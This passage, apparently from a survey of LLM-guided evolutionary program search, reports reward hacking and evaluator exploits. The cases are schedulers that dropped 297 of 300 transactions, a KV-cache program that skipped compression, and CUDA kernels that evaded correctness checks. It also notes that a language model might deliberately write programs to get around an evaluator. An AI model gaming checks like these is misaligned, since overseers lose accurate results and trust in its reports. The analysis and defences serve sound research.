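Even proxies can be too slow to evaluate. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of search out of its experiments, partly because scoring a reinforcement learning algorithm usually requires slow simulations. At an hour per evaluation, 30,000 evaluations would take almost three and a half years on one machine. A designer with less time has to use fewer candidates, noisier scores or a smaller proxy.

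## What happens when a candidate scores well without doing the task?

In one evolutionary search for a faster transaction scheduler, the winning program skipped 297 of the 300 transactions and got nearly five times the score of the best complete schedule. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, traced this result to a gap in the evaluator. Each program had to order three workloads of 100 transactions so that they finished as early as possible, and its score was

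10⁶ / (1 + makespan),

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. The table shows the best program that each of three search systems found in 40 runs. AdaEvolve is an adaptive system related to OpenEvolve and EvoX, and all three used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model.

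| System | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

Only EvoX's program did the whole task, and it ranked last. The other two are evaluator exploits, meaning they score well without achieving the intended objective. In reinforcement learning, this is usually called reward hacking. Under the formula, an empty schedule would have scored a million points if the evaluator had accepted it.

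### How selection multiplies an exploit

Most bugs lower a candidate's score, so selection removes them. An exploit raises the score, so the candidate that contains it becomes a parent and appears in later prompts as an example to build on. A child that keeps the exploit also scores about 21,000, while one that schedules everything scores about 4,400 at best and is soon replaced. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs in the worst run all used the exploit. More than a third of that run's candidates reached the exploit's score.

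An archive offers little protection against this. The 69 programs differed as code, and in a MAP-Elites archive that sorts programs by their code, an exploit would replace the complete scheduler in every cell it reached. The search may also reach the exploit through small improvements, since each transaction left out can shorten the makespan a little more until the schedule is nearly empty.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the three-transaction exploit. At that rate, a study has a 5% chance of encountering it with one run, 14% with three runs, and 87% with 40. Most studies of these systems report between one and three runs, so a flaw like this can go unnoticed for a long time.

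Such a candidate can still distort the results. AdaEvolve's runs averaged 4,766 points, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. But if the two exploits scored about 21,277 each, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, below the averages for both EvoX and OpenEvolve.

### A program that skipped the compression

Poudel and colleagues' search for programs that shrink a language model's KV cache went wrong because of a much smaller change. Two of the four runs with increased diversity produced programs that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that both kept all of them.

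The original code sorted the tokens by importance and kept the last k. A mutation deleted "[-k:]", the slice that selected those tokens, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator tested how well the model answered questions but didn't count the tokens returned. With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 when discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 84.6 for the researchers' published rule.

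In a longer run, the same exploit displaced a good program. After 1,073 iterations, the best program used all three of the better measures of importance and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept the whole cache had replaced it, scoring 95.6. This time the deletion was in code marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention the markers, and the engine didn't reject edits outside them.

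### A correct measurement of the wrong thing

A candidate can exploit an evaluator that has no bugs. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs that reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe from how it is distributed now. It tested each program on a simulated universe whose early state was known. The evaluator measured the correlation between the reconstruction and the true early state at many length scales, then averaged the results with equal weight.

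The search found programs that lost a lot of accuracy at large scales and gained a little at small ones. If there were 50 scales, losing 0.3 at ten of them and gaining 0.1 at the other 40 would raise the average by 0.02. But cosmologists wanted the reconstruction for a signal that lies mainly at large scales, so the programs were scientifically useless.

Li and colleagues added a penalty for low correlation at large scales, and the problem disappeared. With the penalty, the best program evolved from the standard method raised the average correlation from 0.752 to 0.924, and they found no sign of overfitting on other simulations. They could fix the problem easily because they knew which scales mattered and could see the damage in the results, whereas a user without that knowledge would have seen only a rising score.

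### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster CUDA kernels, which are programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as the standard PyTorch versions on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but the paper claimed speedups of 50 times or more for a few operations.

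Outside analysts could not verify the claimed speedups, and Sakana apologised within days. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company said the search had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana had already discarded some early results because kernels reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run, but removing that exploit had left others in place.

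Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, describes a common exploit in which the kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the correct answer. The kernel therefore passes the test in almost no time.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much such flaws affected the results. A revised version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 of the benchmark's tasks, but only 1.49x when tasks with known flaws were excluded. Part of the improvement was real, since the system still made some operations up to 2.5 times faster on a new benchmark with more varied tests.

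Some of the excluded speedups are harder to classify. Certain tasks contained redundant operations, and each task used only one input configuration. A kernel that skips a redundant operation still does what the task requires. It counts as an exploit only because the benchmark's designers wanted kernels that would also work elsewhere.

### Older cases

Researchers saw this behaviour long before language models wrote the mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it, including cases in which evolved candidates exposed bugs that the researchers hadn't noticed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a circuit that Bird and Layzell evolved in 2002 to generate an oscillating signal. The circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead, so it passes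 the test in the laboratory but presumably stops working away from those computers.

Other optimisation methods produce exploits too. In a boat-racing game, a system trained by reinforcement learning went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. In another case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which was enough to earn a high reward.

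### Goodhart's law

A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in 1975. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of the law.

In the regressional variant, described earlier, part of the best-scoring candidate's score is due to chance. In the extremal variant, a relationship between score and quality that holds for ordinary candidates fails for extreme ones. For example, a shorter makespan means a better schedule among schedulers that place every transaction, but only an incomplete schedule achieved a makespan as short as 46.

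In the causal variant, the measure and the goal are usually correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. For example, short programs may often be fast, but a search that rewards short code could shorten the variable names without making the program faster. In the adversarial variant, someone with a different goal manipulates the measure. Random mutations have no goals, so this variant doesn't apply to classical evolutionary search. It might apply when a language model deliberately writes a program to get around the evaluator.

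### Which objectives can a search exploit?

Skalse and colleagues define exactly when a proxy, such as a fitness function, leaves room for an exploit. Let J₁(π) be the expected value of policy π under the intended objective, and J₂(π) its expected value under the proxy. The pair of objectives is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The policy that scores higher on the proxy scores lower on the intended objective. The definition covers any set of candidates, including the schedulers.

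One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the pair is unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the owner.

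This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when all random policies are allowed, a pair of objectives is unhackable only if both rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

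The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist, but a designer still has to find one.

The definition is strict, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes this condition as

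J(π*) < J(π_ref),

where J is the true expected reward, π* is the best policy according to the proxy, and π_ref is the reference policy.

The threshold separates harmful exploits from proxies that merely fall short of the best result, but it depends on the reference. If an existing scheduler places every transaction, AdaEvolve's winner is clearly worse. Whether OpenEvolve's winner is worse depends on how much a lost transaction matters, which the score does not capture.

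### Search pressure and rare errors

For independent sampling, there is a simple measure of how hard a search pushes on its fitness function. Draw n candidates and keep the best. Let u be the share of all possible candidates that score lower than the chosen one. For a random candidate, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but for the best of n it has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, is then

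∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm and no two candidates tie. The formula doesn't apply to evolutionary search, which changes the distribution it draws from in every generation and can push much harder with the same number of candidates.

The same selection pressure can be useful or disastrous, depending on the evaluator's errors. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One evaluator adds a normal error, also with standard deviation 1. Another scores every candidate exactly, except that one in 1,000 is an exploit that scores 20 but has a true quality of −5. The table gives the expected true quality of the winner.

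| Candidates drawn | Divergence | Winner's quality with normal errors | Winner's quality with rare exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.3 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.7 | −5.0 |

With up to 100 candidates, the second evaluator looks at least as good as the first, so a small trial would not reveal the problem. The two differ in how often they make very large errors. The first evaluator's errors are normally distributed, so an error of 20 practically never happens and a higher score remains evidence of higher quality. The second has rare exploits, so a very high score from it is evidence of an exploit.

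Large errors can ruin a search even if they are unrelated to quality. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for x above 1. The largest of 10,000 errors is then typically around 100, while the best true quality is only about 4. The search therefore selects almost entirely for error, and the winner's expected quality falls towards that of a random candidate.

Software evaluators are prone to large errors, because one missing check can change a score by any amount. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one of those studies, optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Capping the score doesn't solve the problem if selection depends on rank. The KV cache exploit scored slightly less than the full cache but still beat every genuine program.

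### Completeness checks

The most direct fix is to check that a candidate has done the whole task. Counting the tokens exposed the KV cache exploit, and counting the transactions would have exposed the incomplete schedules. Poudel and colleagues now require each KV cache program to return exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and no positions outside the text. They reject any program that fails instead of giving it a low score.

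Subtracting a penalty is less reliable. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may break a constraint if doing so raises the score by more than the penalty. In the scheduling task, a penalty of 20 points per missing transaction would put OpenEvolve's winner below the best complete schedule. AdaEvolve's winner would lose 5,940 points but still score 15,337, more than three times the complete schedule's score. Removing its lead would take a penalty of about 57 points per missing transaction.

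Rejecting incomplete candidates avoids this calculation, but it makes fitness sparse if no early candidate completes the task. In that case, the designer can rank incomplete candidates below all complete ones, as in the earlier example of policies that never finished their task.

Google Cloud also advises users to reject programs that contain certain risky commands or change code outside the marked section. The second rule would have stopped the exploit in the longer KV cache run. But checks catch only the kinds of failure their designers thought of, and neither rule would have stopped the earlier exploits, which deleted five characters from code the model was allowed to edit and used no forbidden command.

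### Held-out tests and re-execution

Held-out tests use inputs that the search never sees, so they can expose programs that work only on the inputs used for scoring. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) analyses Sakana's failure as a case of this problem. A kernel should perform its operation on every input shape in a declared class, but the benchmark tested only particular shapes. The paper proposes requiring tests on other shapes from the same class.

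New inputs don't help if the held-out evaluator has the same flaw as the original. A scheduler that places only one transaction per workload gets a high score on every new workload until someone checks that all the transactions were placed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests added little to the detection of reward hacking by coding agents, but that a language model judging the solutions was highly effective in clear cases. The study didn't involve evolutionary search, but it supports checking how a program works as well as what it scores.

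Held-out tests also lose value with repeated use. Once their results influence which candidates survive, the tests become part of the fitness function, and the search can exploit them too. Google Cloud therefore recommends validating the winning candidates on held-out data after the experiment.

Another option is to re-run the programs and inspect what they do. Oved and colleagues did this for programs from five tasks, with 120 search runs per task. They re-ran a candidate only when it would have beaten the best valid one so far, which took about six re-runs per search run instead of 200. The table shows what the original evaluators accepted and how many search runs such a program won.

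| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Winners affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | A plan that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | A working plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A program that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
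| Placing points in a triangle | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The two geometry evaluators fully checked their own output, which probably explains why they had no exploits. For the language-model task, the logs already recorded how many requests each program answered, so the researchers could exclude the failures without re-running anything. How often exploits appear may also depend on the language model. In the scheduling task, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced none among 118 winners, although a model with GPT-5 mini's exploit rate would also have about a 5% chance of producing none.

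Re-running the programs did not reveal the false prices at first. The broadcast evaluator calculated the cost from network data that the program supplied, so a second run gave the same false price. The researchers caught it only by comparing the supplied network with the real one. Seven broadcast winners could not be re-run. In three scheduling runs, programs using the exploit had filled the top of the archive, so the researchers dropped those runs from the comparison.

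### Reviewers and proofs

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. Reviewers caught the KV cache exploit because a score looked too good, and outside analysts exposed Sakana's false speedups. But people can read only a few of the thousands of programs a search produces, and five missing characters are easy to overlook. Reviewers might never notice an exploit with a modest score.

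Language models can review far more programs. Lange and colleagues tuned three language-model reviewers to find faults in CUDA kernels, and their accuracy was 82% for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors. These figures come from datasets of only 30 kernels each.

A search that keeps only what an imperfect reviewer accepts can also come to favour candidates that exploit the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 27% of faulty kernels and its mistakes are independent, there is a 96% chance that it accepts at least one of ten faulty kernels. Lange and colleagues use reviewers to decide which kernels to test on real hardware, so they don't rely on the reviewers' judgement alone.

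A formal proof can go further than tests because it can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. But the specification may leave out part of the task. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof of this would be correct. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

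The transaction scheduler has the same problem. Its evaluator required only a valid ordering of whatever transactions the schedule contained, and AdaEvolve's program met that requirement. Even with a proof that the program always met it, the schedule would still have been missing 297 transactions. Requiring every transaction to appear exactly once would rule out this exploit, but the designer has to realise that the requirement is missing. In MadEvolve's case, even a proof that a program achieved the highest possible average correlation would not have shown whether cosmologists could use the reconstruction.

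## Does evolution beat simpler search at the same cost?

An evolutionary search is worth its added complexity only if it finds better candidates than a simpler search would with the same resources. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, which never builds on earlier candidates.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should use the same language model, prompt, search space, evaluator and amount of compute. Otherwise any of these could explain the result.

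The prompt can matter a great deal. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, since chance would produce a split this favourable to the hints one time in five even if the prompt made no difference.

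Giving both methods the same prompt can also favor one of them. The hints in the prompt lowered the best result of independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626, perhaps because they were written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave every method a minimal prompt in their main comparison.

### Proposals, tokens and dollars

Researchers usually match compute by giving each method the same number of candidates. This favours evolution, because each evolved candidate uses more tokens: its prompt includes earlier programs, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved and colleagues measured the difference in 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. An evolved proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, on average 5.7 times as many as an independent sample, which used 4,000 to 6,000.

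Suppose one sample in 100 solves a problem. A hundred samples will include a solution 63% of the time, but 570 will include one 99.7% of the time. In a comparison at equal numbers of candidates, sampling would succeed 63% of the time, although it could have reached 99.7% with the tokens evolution used for its 100 candidates. Comparing at equal numbers of model calls hardly helps, because an evolutionary call still used more than three times as many tokens as a sampling call.

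Token counts are an imperfect measure of cost too. The model probably reads most of the extra tokens rather than writing them, and providers usually charge less for reading. Suppose the model writes 4,000 tokens for either a sample or a proposal, but reads 1,000 for the sample and 24,500 for the proposal. The proposal uses 5.7 times as many tokens, but if each token written costs eight times as much as each token read, its price is only 1.7 times as high. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, a ShinkaEvolve program even cost slightly less than an independent sample, possibly because ShinkaEvolve used cheaper models for some of the work.

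The right unit for comparing methods depends on which resource is scarce. If testing one candidate costs several dollars, as with agent scaffolds, the number of evaluations matters most. If time is short, sampling has an advantage because all its candidates can run in parallel. On the mathematical problems described next, the simple methods took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

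### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues gave each method $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models throughout. Besides independent sampling, they tested a sequential version that generates 20 programs, shows the model three that ran successfully, along with their scores, and asks for new programs. The three are chosen at random, regardless of score. After ten rounds, the search starts again.

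The table shows five of the nine problems. The Heilbronn problem asks for 11 points in a triangle, placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The kissing number is the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one, here in 11 dimensions. Higher values are better for every problem shown except the uncertainty inequality.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve (published) |
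|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn problem | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The results give no good reason to prefer ShinkaEvolve to sequential sampling, but they don't show that independent sampling is generally as good as ShinkaEvolve.

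Results in other domains were also mixed. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems, with 50 programs per problem. The machine-learning tests compared them with AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine-learning competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two of ten competitions, and sequential sampling did so in six.

### Changing the problem instead of the search

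The uncertainty inequality concerns how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in Gideoni and colleagues' test matched it. The researchers then changed the formulation to allow sums of eight terms of a series instead of only the first four, and rescaled the terms to reduce numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

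Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When the researchers limited the radius of each circle to 0.1, all three methods ended at the same total of 2.514. On problems like these, every method can reach the best score the formulation allows, so a better search can't improve the result. The methods ended at different scores on the Heilbronn problem, so the search limited at least some of them.

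The starting program can also account for much of a result. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, September 2026) reported ten new packing records for $27.72 in model costs. The system repeatedly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to improve the best solver so far. But the simple solver it started from had beaten all ten previous records before the first model call, and it accounted for at least three quarters of the total improvement. Nearly all of the remaining gain came from the first $5 of model calls. Sander didn't compare the system with independent sampling, so some of that gain might have been possible without evolution.

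### How the number of runs changes the ranking

The ranking of evolutionary systems can depend on how many runs each one gets. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues ran AdaEvolve, EvoX and OpenEvolve 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the highest expected score from a single run, 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX, but EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350 when the best of 40 runs was taken. A system with less consistent results can gain more from extra runs, because only the best run counts.

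The ranking changed more on the task of broadcasting data between sites, where EvoX rose from last place to first. However, the later audit found that EvoX's top program on that task had misreported its price, so the reversal may not be real.

### Evolution and sampling at equal tokens

In their second study, Oved and colleagues compared the three evolutionary systems with a pool of 8,000 independent samples per task. They matched total tokens and removed programs that exploited the evaluators. The table shows evolution's score divided by that of independent sampling, so 1.04 means evolution scored 4% higher. Each range covers the three systems.

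| Task | Equal number of proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Broadcasting data | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Serving a language model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution led sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 system-task pairs and trailed slightly in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%.

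Oved and colleagues argue that evolution's apparent advantage often comes from how the search budget is counted, but comparing methods at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of proposals changed the results less than this suggests. The average ratio fell only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 leads were already 5% or less at equal numbers of proposals. Extra samples did little because most tasks had reached diminishing returns. The last doubling of the sample raised the score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, by 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and by 3.6% on broadcasting. The audit had a larger effect, because excluding the incomplete schedules reduced AdaEvolve's score on transaction scheduling from five times that of sampling to 1.02 times.

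A lead of a few per cent can also be important. EvoX's 4% lead on circle packing implies that independent sampling reached a total radius of only about 2.53. AlphaEvolve had improved the previous record of 2.634 by less than 0.1%, so a 4% gap separates an ordinary packing from a record. (Gideoni and colleagues' independent samples reached 2.632, but they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model.)

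### The case for evolution

Evolution's leads at equal tokens are probably lower bounds, because the samples ran out when evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded proposals and its scores were still rising. This argument is weaker for broadcasting, where more samples were also still helping.

The size of the lead also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again led by a wide margin on the Heilbronn problem (17% to 26%) and by 1% to 7% on circle packing. Oved and colleagues tested the other three tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and evolution led by at least 6% in all nine pairs. On broadcasting, where the methods had been nearly equal with GPT-5 mini, it led by 53% to 59%. The finding that evolution rarely leads by more than 5% is therefore specific to GPT-5 mini.

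Evolution has also done well on some tasks outside mathematics and systems engineering. Lee and colleagues found that Mind Evolution beat independent sampling on travel and meeting plans when they controlled for the cost of running the model. *EvoFlux* (2026) evolved sequences of tool calls for small language models. On three of four models, it beat ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with actions, while using between 1/22 and 1/3 as many tokens. Choosing at random from EvoFlux's candidates did worse than its guided selection, so the gain didn't come only from generating many different candidates.

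Larger budgets could favour evolution more. AlphaEvolve's kissing number of 593 is far above the 438 that sampling reached for $20. Google hasn't disclosed the cost, but Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. FunSearch spent $800 to $1,400 generating two million programs for one instance of a mathematical problem, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026). Experiments at $20 can't show how the methods compare at that scale. But there is some evidence against a general advantage for complex systems. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas and others in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

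### How much machinery does a search need?

Building on earlier programs may help even if archives and islands don't. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested an evolutionary search with a population of one, meaning it keeps only the best program so far. Each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edited versions of that program, and the best of these replaces the current program if it scores at least as high.

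Hill sampling beat repeated sampling from the original program on two of three mathematical problems and tied on the third. It also set a circle-packing record among published methods, though by less than a hundred-millionth. On one problem, Beck and colleagues added several ways to increase variety, including prompts with deliberately dissimilar programs and 64 separate subpopulations, but none brought a significant improvement. However, they chose this problem because it needed the fewest rounds, and a shorter search has less time to converge prematurely. Each method had only three runs, and the language model differed for each problem.

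Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search designs with more than 3.1 million model calls. They used four language models on three mathematical problems, giving 12 model-problem pairs. The baseline again edited only the best program so far. For each design, they estimated the chance that its best result from five runs would beat the baseline's on at least seven of the 12 pairs. That chance would average about 39% for a design exactly as good as the baseline.

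The highest-ranked design picked a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time and scored 91%. Its advantage wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of designs tested. The full OpenEvolve design ranked last with 3%. This is also weak evidence that it is worse than the baseline, because one of 30 equally good designs could easily score that low by chance. Gupta and colleagues didn't include independent sampling, so their results don't show whether editing beats starting afresh.

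Choosing a design during the search gave better results. The best schedule started 12 runs with various designs, then cut them to five after 25% of a full run, two after 50% and one after 75%. This used as much compute as five full runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full runs of the baseline. The Heilbronn problem accounted for almost nine tenths of the gain.

### When evolution is likely to pay

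Evolution probably helps on the Heilbronn problem because a good arrangement of points can be improved many times. Editing earlier candidates should help most when a complete solution is hard to write in one attempt but a partial one is easy to improve. Travel planning with Mind Evolution fits this description. So do machine-learning competitions, where first attempts almost always hit errors and even the sampling methods needed a debugging step.

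Evolution helps less when independent samples already score close to the best achievable, or when the formulation rules out anything better. It is also wasteful when only numerical settings remain to be improved. For mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues suggest using evolution to change a program's structure and an ordinary optimiser to tune its settings.

These patterns come from few tasks, and the Gemini results show that changing the model can reverse a prediction based on the task alone, so a short trial with the intended model is safer. The user can draw independent samples until the best score levels off, then spend the same amount on editing the best program. The trial shouldn't be too short, because in Gupta and colleagues' data, a run's early rank correlated with its final rank at no more than 0.47 after a tenth of the run, but at above 0.7 by the halfway point for 11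 of the 12 pairs.

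## What does evolutionary search show about setting objectives for learned systems?

Evolutionary search can shape a learning system's objective in two ways. It can choose the reward that a learner trains on, so the designer only has to specify how to score the trained learner. It can also select systems directly for their behaviour, and a selected system may end up with an objective that nobody wrote down. In both cases, the objective can differ from the fitness function. This difference can help the learner when the search chooses a reward, and the designer can inspect that reward. But if the system acquires its own objective, the difference may stay hidden until conditions change.

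### The optimal reward problem

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward function before it can learn, and the standard theory leaves open where that function comes from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed judging a reward by the agent it produces. Take a learning agent, a set of environments and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole life. For each candidate reward r, the agent learns in an environment drawn from the set, which produces a history h. The optimal reward is

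r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the maximum runs over the candidate rewards, and E is the average over environments and over chance events. The agent never observes F and only tries to collect r.

Singh and colleagues found many rewards that worked better than the obvious choice of rewarding the agent whenever its fitness rises. In their first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. A meal stopped its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 10% per step. The corners holding food and water changed from one environment to the next, so each agent had to learn its own route.

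The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While the agent is hungry, which is most of the time, this reward penalises thirst by 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty. The size of the penalty also mattered, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst were rarely thirsty but ate too little.

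The penalty helps because it gives the agent immediate feedback that drinking was useful. Without it, the agent has to learn this from meals that come at least five moves later, and the chance that it will go five steps without becoming thirsty is only 59%. The agents used Q-learning, which eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it gets, so with unlimited experience the fitness-based reward would probably have been good enough. The advantage of the other rewards comes from the learner's limits. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) makes this claim for limited agents in general, and *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains the optimal reward problem the same way.

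The best reward is also hackable under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition. An agent that stays at the water and never eats receives about −0.01 per step. One that drinks and eats once every thousand steps, and is thirsty the rest of the time, receives about −0.05. The first agent therefore receives more reward despite having lower fitness. This does no harm here because the learner discovers how to eat regularly, which earns far more reward than either behavior.

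### Opening empty boxes

In the second experiment, food was inside two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness.

The best of about 54,000 rewards for this condition gave −0.05 for being hungry in general but only −0.01 for being hungry with one box half open. The agents learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty. When food appeared, they began collecting it at nearly their final rate, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning then. Singh and colleagues compare the early behaviour to play and curiosity.

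Such a reward is good only for the environments it was chosen for. If the boxes were permanently empty, these agents would presumably keep opening them.

Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a coarse list of values instead of evolving them. Running one life per reward in the first experiment takes 243 million steps, and they needed many lives per reward to average out chance. A richer set of rewards would be too large to list, but evolutionary search could explore it without testing every reward.

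### Evolved rewards and learning rules

Researchers had the idea of evolving what a learner learns from before the problem was formalized. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a 1991 algorithm that evolved the initial weights of two networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated them.

*Eureka* (2023) evolved rewards written as code. The language model GPT-4 wrote several reward functions for a simulated robot task, and reinforcement learning trained a policy on each one. The system scored the policies on the task and gave GPT-4 the best reward function with a summary of how training had gone, so it could write better ones. The evolved rewards matched or beat rewards written by human experts on all the tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 tasks that required dexterous hands. Removing the detailed feedback on training lowered the average score on the first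 set by 28.6%.

Most of the evolved rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, yet many worked better. That fits the thirst experiment, in which a useful reward didn't have to resemble the goal. But the comparison used the same task score that guided the search, so it doesn't show that the evolved rewards captured the designers' wishes better than the human rewards did. If a walking task counts only speed, a reward that produces a fast but damaging gait will still score well.

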